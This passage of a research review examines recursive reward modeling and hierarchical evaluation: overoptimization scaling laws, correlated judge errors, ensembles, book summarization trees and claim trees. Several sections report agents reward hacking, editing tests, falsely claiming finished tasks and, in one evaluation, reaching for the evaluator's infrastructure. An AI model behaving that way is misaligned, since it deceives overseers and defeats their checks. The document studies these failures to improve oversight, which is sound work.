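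where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero, no better than the original model, at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the decline to distribution shift. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to favor length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where more length no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and so resisted optimization better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The model being optimized exploited the proxy about as much with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2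 billion.

Retraining the reward model as the agent learns, as Leike and colleagues recommended, should help with part of the problem. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds. Even if they do, retraining does not recover what is lost to ordinary noise, as in the best-of-100 example.

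The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out mistakes by human judges. Gao and colleagues mention recursive reward modeling as a way to reduce those mistakes. But even if assistance made every human judgment correct, a reward model trained on the judgments would still copy them imperfectly, and an agent could exploit the errors. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences.

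In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more optimization a reward model can take when it has more training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of responses. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

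The benefit of additional judgments therefore shrinks quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This could matter in a hierarchy, because a judgment near the root requires the user to read several reports and so takes more work than one at a leaf. If the upper levels have fewer judgments to train on, they can tolerate less optimization, although the logarithm keeps the difference fairly small.

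### Cheating by current agents

An agent that can run code and edit files may also be able to tamper with the check. The security startup Gray Swan has published reward hacking rates for many recent models across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with rates of 50.9% and 62.8%.

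The low rates show that training capable agents does not inevitably produce reward hacking. However, Gray Swan argues that the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. A tree with many leaves also provides many chances. If each of 125 leaf assistants had one chance to cheat and took it 0.8% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would cheat in 63% of evaluations. At 4.1%, at least one would cheat in almost every evaluation. Actual rates could be much lower, since most evaluation tasks offer fewer temptations than a test of cheating does.

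Other tests give different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that checks the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where models have to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to access AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably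 reveal cheating, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

Some results are more encouraging. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents the chance to hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files, and found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to produce this behavior with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but reinforcement learning produced it less readily than they expected. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In separate fine-tuning experiments, however, OpenAI's open models picked up a general tendency to cheat more easily.

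### What selection does to a tree

In the all-must-pass tree described earlier, a leaf that misses 2% of flaws limits the chance of a false pass to 2% for a single novel, however deep the tree is. But if an agent writes 100 novels that all have a flaw the leaf checks for, and the leaf's misses are independent, the probability that the leaf passes at least one is 87%. Training then makes the agent more likely to write novels like the ones that passed. The agent learns little if they passed by chance, but it learns to hide the flaw if they share something that hides it.

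The leaf assistants have been through the same process. In the earlier example, the summarizing assistant learned to skip contradictions because the user approved a few faulty summaries. It could learn the same habit even if the user never made a mistake. If its reward model slightly overrates summaries that read smoothly, leaving out a contradiction earns a higher score. A small flaw in one reward model then becomes a blind spot in the evaluation of the next agent, and training pushes that agent to exploit it.

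The added error $b$ depends on how strongly training optimizes each assistant. The carry-over $a$ also rises when the next agent learns to produce work that its assistants misjudge. A carry-over measured on ordinary novels before training could therefore be much too low for the novels the agent writes afterwards.

An assistant might also carry a habit of cheating into more important work. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking in tasks where it did little harm raised their rate of successful reward hacking in tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit transfer. But a hierarchy might use similar formats for its small and large evaluations too, particularly if the agents are copies of one model.

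### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models as evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Two studies from 2025 tested this on large numbers of models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in such cases, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

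Comparing agreement with random choice overstates how much models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. But a judge that shares a mistake will miss it whatever the cause. Shared mistakes are also hard to avoid by choosing a judge from another company. In a regression that accounted for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.

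Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Shared errors can greatly increase false passes. Suppose an assistant and its judge each get 20% of four-choice questions wrong, and the judge passes any answer that matches its own. If they err independently and pick wrong answers at random, the judge passes about 7% of the assistant's wrong answers. If they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm, the judge passes 12%. If the judge also errs on 60% of the questions the assistant gets wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, it passes 36%. This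 second 60% is hypothetical, since the Helm figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree, taking into account the probabilities they give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

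Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Goel and colleagues measured the models' accuracy and their similarity to the judges on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, a Qwen model from Alibaba, rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation between marks and similarity, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

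They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, better evaluators in a hierarchy would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be harder for other models to catch. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now well behind the best, so the correlation could be quite different for current models judging long pieces of work.

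The same paper has some evidence that a model need not learn its supervisor's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had been fine-tuned for the task. Averaged over 15 tasks, the small supervisors were 79.2% accurate and the large models reached 82.5% after training. The gains were greater where the supervisor and student had initially made different mistakes.

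### What ensembles of reward models fixed

Leike and colleagues had suggested ensembles as one way to reduce errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea on reward models. When they optimized a language model against one reward model, the language model's score from another reward model trained on the same data did not improve. The language model had therefore learned to exploit some errors specific to the first reward model, and averaging the scores of several reward models can cancel such errors.

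Ensembles reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model, even when their members differed only in the random seed of the final fine-tuning. They worked better when the members also differed in their pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. But some reward hacking survived even in these better ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

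In the best-of-100 example, suppose the user ranks the outputs by the average of five reward models instead of by one. If the models' errors are independent, the error in the winner's score falls from 1.8 points to about 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 1.2, and adding more models would not bring it below 1.0, because selection still favors outputs that all the models overrate.

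Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation ensembles need and making them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network and differ only in small added parts, and others made by averaging the parameters of several trained models. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but it may also remove some of the ensemble's benefit if useful differences arise during pretraining.

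### Sound results and an overconfident conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues apply both problems to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making their successors safe. One generation of agents gathers evidence on whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the evidence looks reassuring, developers deploy the next generation, which then helps assess the one after it. Like the argument by induction for recursive reward modeling, the plan depends on each step being reliable enough to support the next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

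Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a body of research has 10 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 10 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find half of all the errors. If training removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one error of the first type and nine of the second remain. The research now has half as many errors, but the same reviewers catch only 18% of them. A clean review is therefore weaker evidence than before that a particular piece of work is sound.

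Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Reviewers also miss more when the volume of work makes them hurry. And if agents start to design the measures of success that other agents optimize, a flaw in one measure can affect all the research that uses it.

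Most errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. A person who knows that a task is impossible can see at once that a claim of success is false. The judge that did well in Gabor and colleagues' tests was also assessing clear cases. Its results give reason to expect that AI reviewers can remove much of the obvious cheating from a hierarchy, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers would catch a misjudgment that looks reasonable to both people and models.

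Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose a reader starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper halves the odds of it. If the papers are independent, the ten together reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing either way. If their results don't change that 20%, the probability of scheming is

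$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 10\%$$

This is a hundred times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake. One good test of the theory itself might bring the figure below 10%, but more papers based on the same theory could not.

A user who sees several favorable reports has to know how far they depend on one another, but recursive reward modeling does not specify how a node should handle this dependence. Some dependence is easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs is not enough. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the results easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on that agent's judgment about which papers matter.

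They suggest two ways forward. One is to map the dependence between pieces of evidence with networks of conditional probabilities, as engineers who write safety cases for other industries already do. The other is to have an agent run a small number of new experiments designed to capture what a large body of research has found, which would leave people with less to check and fewer dependencies to model. How well either would work for judging AI systems is still unknown.

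How pessimistic to be also depends on how much different safety methods fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods, including debate and iterated amplification, against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a task whose results are no easier to evaluate than to produce. Many of the conditions threatened several methods, but the methods also differed noticeably in which conditions threatened them. The comparison is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often any condition would occur. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different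 circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

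## OpenAI's recursive book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a hierarchy of this kind to summarize whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the project. The team chose novels because they believed narrative fiction was the hardest kind of text to summarize. A labeler needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the hierarchy took.

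The language model was GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the quality of its summaries is mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because people gave feedback at every level of a real tree, and Wu and colleagues described what went wrong in some detail.

### The tree and its training

A fixed program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This continued until one summary, of up to 384 tokens, covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passage summaries and 20 summaries at the next level, and the tree of summaries usually had a depth of three. Since a passage from late in a novel makes little sense alone, the model also read as many earlier summaries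 from the same level as would fit in its input.

Wu and colleagues used one model for all the summaries after finding that it did better than separate models for the leaves and level 1. Labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. Each summary received its own reward, which was not passed down to the summaries it was based on. A leaf summary of a mystery could therefore omit a clue that mattered only in the last chapter without lowering its reward.

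Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the tree divides the writing as well as the evaluation. Wu and colleagues still count the method as a form of recursive reward modeling, because the lower summaries let a person judge a higher one without reading the book.

### Correct labels, wrong summaries

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the leaf level, a model had written that text, so a labeler could judge a summary correctly against it but still misjudge how well the summary represented the book.

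Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. Somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance. The leaf passage doesn't make that clear, and the model summarized the request as one for "her hand in marriage." A labeler at level 1 might then have to choose between a summary that mentions the proposal and one that leaves it out. The instructions penalize omitting important events, and a marriage proposal is certainly important in a novel. A careful labeler would choose the summary with the mistake, and the reward model would learn from that choice.

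The mistake also makes the event more likely to survive. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, so most events disappear on the way up, and a dance would probably be one of them. Suppose 10% of the statements in the leaf summaries are false. If true and false statements are equally likely to survive, the share stays at 10%, a carry-over of 1, and each level adds its own mistakes. If false statements are twice as likely to survive, their share rises to 18%, 31% and 47% over three levels, even if no level adds new ones. If they are half as likely to survive, perhaps because they clash with the rest of the story, their share falls to 1.4% after three levels. Wu and colleagues have no data on which of these cases is closest to the truth.

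In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say they would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covers. Labelers could have used the lower-level summaries as an aid and checked the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but they decided against it because their models could not take in enough text and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' job. It would probably have helped most with errors that look odd. A labeler would have had little reason to check a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel, for example, because it would seem plausible.

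### Ratings of whole books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. On average, the human summaries were much better.

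Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising because the final summary reflects errors from every level. That explanation is reasonable, but the two sets of ratings used different standards. Raters of the final summaries had read the book, while raters of individual tasks had seen only the input. A whole novel is also harder to cover in a few hundred tokens than a short passage. Measuring the carry-over would require rating the same summaries at each level against both their input and the book. Wu and colleagues did not do this, so their statement that errors "compound at each composition task" is an interpretation of the results.

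Some of the published summaries show the kind of error one would expect. In a summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* that was rated 2, Mo dies when a camper crashes and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. In the novel, Mo's friend Finn dies and tells the story as a ghost. First-person passages often don't name the narrator, so the model may have misidentified her in a lower-level summary, though the final summary alone can't confirm this. Wu and colleagues listed confusion between characters first among the problems labelers reported, and suspected that joining summaries together made it worse.

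Omissions were common too. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A side experiment suggests that information gets lost partly because the lower-level summaries are written without knowledge of what the upper levels will need. Wu and colleagues checked whether the final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. Ordinary summaries answered 10 correctly, compared with 29 when the model was given the question at every step of the tree. This was a small, informal check by the researchers themselves, but it is a good reason to include the root question in every leaf task of an evaluation tree.

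### More training at the top

Wu and colleagues also trained a model on only the first level-1 node of each book and the leaves below it. It summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, although it had not been trained at levels 2 and 3. This is encouraging, but every task in the tree had nearly the same form. In a hierarchy where one assistant checks proofs and another assesses prose, training on the lower levels might not generalize so easily to the upper ones.

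It also means that human feedback at the upper levels brought little improvement. The last model trained on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues discuss several possible reasons:

- They had done little tuning of the training settings for their largest model, because of the cost.
- Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although most of the tasks in a real tree are. An earlier full-tree model had indeed become worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. But the last model was worse at every level, so this explanation seems unlikely.
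- Input summaries get worse higher up the tree, which makes them harder to judge. Labelers agreed with each other less when they considered the input less coherent.

It is only a conjecture that the observed fall in agreement harmed the training. If it did, a bad summary passes false content up to the next level and also makes the labels there noisier, so the model learns less. Both effects increase the carry-over of errors. However, Wu and colleagues say that most of their explanations don't account for the decline in the last model, and that they can't rule out a bug or chance variation between training runs. That decline is therefore weak evidence of compounding.

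### Learning from its own summaries

The upper levels had a further problem, which Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Suppose the first version of the model writes the leaf summaries, and the second version learns to combine them. When the second version is used, it writes the leaf summaries too. Their style and mistakes differ from the first version's, so at level 1 the model has to combine texts unlike those it was trained on. Another round of training produces a third version and a new mismatch. The effect is stronger later in the book and higher in the tree, where more of the input depends on the model's earlier outputs.

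Reinforcement learning can change a model's summaries in strange ways. When Wu and colleagues started new runs from the previous reinforcement-learned model, the model increasingly tended to begin summaries by saying that a character "reflects." A dozen such summaries in a row would be an unusual text for any model to summarize. Wu and colleagues therefore started each new run from a model trained only to imitate human examples.

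OpenAI's main remedy was to train from the bottom up, the order Leike had described in his 2019 interview. The researchers began with only the leaves, added the first level-1 task once the leaf summaries looked reasonable, and then moved to the whole tree. They used their judgment to decide when to move on, without a fixed threshold.

Wu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that additional rounds of leaf training generally led to better-rated summaries at level 1. This suggests that better leaf summaries improve the summaries built from them. But the same model wrote the summaries at both levels, so leaf training may instead have made it better at summarizing in general. Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure how severe the distribution shift was.

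The tree makes some errors easier to find. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can look for it in the summaries one level down, then follow it to the original passage. In an average tree this means reading about 20 short summaries and one passage instead of the whole book. Wu and colleagues say they could often tell where a mistake had led to a wrong answer. But an omission leaves no statement to trace, and a reader will only trace a false statement if they doubt it.

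### Reading the whole text at once

Models can now read a whole novel at once, which removes the original reason for splitting it up. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared the two approaches using Meta's Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, on 194 recent books averaging 133,000 tokens and 151 sets of court documents. The model either read the text directly, up to its limit, or summarized chunks of 8,000 tokens and merged the summaries.

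With the larger Llama model, merging produced book summaries that agreed more closely with experts' summaries, scoring 42.2 against 35.2 for the other method on a measure that compares individual facts. The two methods scored almost the same, 57.8 and 57.9, on an automatic check against the book itself. The smaller model scored lower on this check with merging (55.8) than with the other method (60.7). Merging therefore helped the models cover what experts considered important but did not make the summaries more faithful to the book.

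Ou and Lapata then gave the model passages from the original text at each merge, much as Wu and colleagues had wanted to do for their labelers. In the best version, agreement with the experts rose from 42.2 to 45.6. They also checked by hand the claims in the summaries of one novel. With the added passages, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 60.0% for direct reading. The two merging percentages are consistent with only 22 claims per summary, so the difference between them may be just three claims. When the passages replaced the lower summaries, only 48.8% of the claims were correct.

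Ou and Lapata say that merging can amplify hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but their experiments compare finished summaries and do not track errors from one level to the next.

### Recursive language models

A fixed program built the tree in the book experiment, but in more recent systems the model builds it while working. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it directly to the model. The model writes code that examines parts of the text, sends them to other model calls, and combines the answers. At a maximum depth of 0, the model can only run code. At depth 1 it can also call ordinary language models, and at greater depths those models can make calls of their own.

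The table shows scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The first task is to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, and the second is to answer questions about a large body of code.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 58 | 17.3 | 66 |
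| 1 | 58.0 | 62 | 23.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66 | 19.0 | 54 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 58 | 21.1 | 44 |

More depth helped GPT-5 a lot on the pairs, while Qwen3-Coder got steadily worse on the code questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to Qwen3-Coder making many more syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the calls below. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which extra levels help only if each one adds few enough mistakes. But they counted syntax errors only at depth 1. Qwen3-Coder also improved with more depth on a research task with 1,000 documents, from 46 to about 69. The pairs task has only 20 questions, so small differences in those columns mean little.

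Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested newer open models on a related task, with 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. Splitting up the text therefore lowered the score when the model could already handle all of it. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same conditions, but it scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the apparent benefit of recursion may be misleading. For both models, the difference between one level and two is fewer than two questions.

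### Separate contexts

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) argue in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that recursion might also limit the spread of errors. In their system, each subtask has its own context (the text the model can see). When the model finishes a subtask, it passes only the answer to the parent task and discards the working, so a mistake in the working can't directly affect the parent task or the other subtasks. They present this as a partial protection and don't measure its effect separately.

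Errors can spread within one context. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) found in experiments that replacing the first error in an answer about an obscure topic halved the number of later errors. The replacement helped even when it was also false, which suggests that the models had been building on their own first mistake.

A wrong answer to a subtask still reaches the parent. In *Re-Tuning*, Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to add long numbers recursively. To add 1234 and 5678, for example, the model first calls itself to add 234 and 678. The researchers checked every level for mistakes, including those that a later level corrected. The models almost never recovered from a mistake when adding, but they recovered more often in part of a task that involved choosing numbers from a list.

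The smaller model's accuracy was about 90% for 40-digit numbers and about 50% for 60-digit numbers. Every 60-digit problem contains a 40-digit one, so if the model never recovers from an error, the added error $b$ is about 3% at each of the 20 levels nearest the root and about 0.3% at each of the 40 levels below. The models had trained on numbers of at most 15 digits, and on long problems they often failed to write out the next subproblem correctly.

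Yang, Srebro and Li tested their system on a 4×4 version of Go, where small models had to work out the winner by reproducing an exact solver's search. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got the whole search right 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one context. On positions like those in training, the single-context model named the right winner 96.9% of the time but gave a valid proof only 81.6% of the time, so checking only its final answers would have missed most of its faulty reasoning.

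A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the advantage on longer problems comes more from hiding misleading clues than from containing mistakes. It found that with enough data, a model that saw the full text matched the recursive model on problems like those in training but failed on somewhat longer ones, where the recursive model stayed accurate. A model with the full text in view can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer throughout the training data. Separate contexts prevent such shortcuts by keeping the misleading values out of view.

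This works only if the subtask contains everything needed to solve it. The *Pride and Prejudice* passage was misread because it had been separated from the rest of the book, and the evidence that the request was for a dance was elsewhere in the chapter.

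## Ought's claim trees, judged one step at a time

People can also lose context when they judge an argument in pieces, much as OpenAI's model did with *Pride and Prejudice*. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organization Ought tested whether a group of people could tell true claims from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument. All the judges were human, so weak AI systems cannot explain the errors.

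### The experiment

An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, the expert built an argument for it from subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined each step.

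Ought made three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, which rested on quotes. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought counts the quotes as a level, so even its depth-2 trees have only one layer of evaluations below the root.

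A tree passed only if every step in it passed. In debate, a related method, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before deciding.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, the trees contained 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree. Judges made 2,722 judgments across the three versions, and at least four people judged each step.

| Depth | True claims passed | False claims passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
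|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed. The first two rows include two extra trees. At depth 2 the judges passed only one false claim, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

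These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the passing rule after seeing the data. The rule specified which percentile of the judgments counted as the group's verdict on a step, and the threshold that verdict had to reach. For each depth, Ought picked the combination with the highest recall among those with precision above 80%. At depth 2 this was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a step passed roughly when its most skeptical judge gave it at least a 23% chance. On the same judgments, accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and 0.55 with the median and a 75% threshold. Precision was only 0.60 in both cases.

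The rule of following the most skeptical judge did well partly because the judges were too trusting. Their average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert considered the claim false. But under this rule, a step is more likely to fail when more people judge it, and the number of judges varied from step to step.

The results suggest that judging steps is better than guessing. When people saw only the claim and had to call it true or false, they were right 20 times out of 51. But there is little evidence that the second level helped. Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly, and some depth-2 judges saw more text than any depth-1 judge did. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and the arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees.

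### The cost of requiring every step to pass

Suppose judges wrongly fail a sound step 10% of the time, independently of one another. Over 4.2 steps, they reject

$$1 - 0.9^{4.2} \approx 36\%$$

of sound claims. The actual rate at the fitted settings was 58%, which corresponds to wrongly failing about 19% of sound steps if every step was equally risky.

Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5, which would have about 150 steps with the same branching. The earlier all-must-pass tree, with 125 leaves, rejected 92% of sound work even though each leaf erred only 2% of the time.

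### What the judges missed

To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 9 false passes and 12 false fails, though the accuracy it reports for this setting fits 8 false passes better than 9. Many of the misjudged trees had more than one cause of error.

In eight of the nine false passes, judges didn't notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Eight of the nine also contained steps that were too complex. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three false passes, root claims that were not clearly false contributed to three, and badly chosen rebuttals contributed to two.

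One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. All of this could be true without the reviewer being glad that the political statement had spread, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Somebody judging only one subclaim could not have caught the mistake. The judges at the root could have, but they had to notice what the subclaims left out, and the second expert could not point out the omission because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

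Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats," by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them was a college graduate, but the evidence was hard to fit into a short quote. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. Given only the quote $q$, the claim $S$ looks likely, but given the full text $t$ as well, it does not:

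$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

Loss of context also caused false fails. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, one reviewer conveyed that a film was good by describing its heroine's bad luck at length, and no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality. In five cases, it was debatable whether the root claim was true. Three trees had too little evidence, three had poorly defined claims, and three had subclaims that were too specific. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false fails. The judges may have been right to reject some of these arguments, even though the claims were true.

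Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotes, and making each step simpler. Both changes could help, but Ought tested neither. Simpler steps also make the trees larger, so more steps have to pass.

### More votes on the same evidence

Part of the trouble was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. Adding judges reduces this kind of noise but does not restore the missing context. Dietrich and List (2004) explain why in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads all of them.

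Let $\pi$ be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and $M$ the probability that the majority reads it as an ideal observer would. If both are the same for true and false claims, the majority is right with probability

$$\pi M + (1-\pi)(1-M)$$

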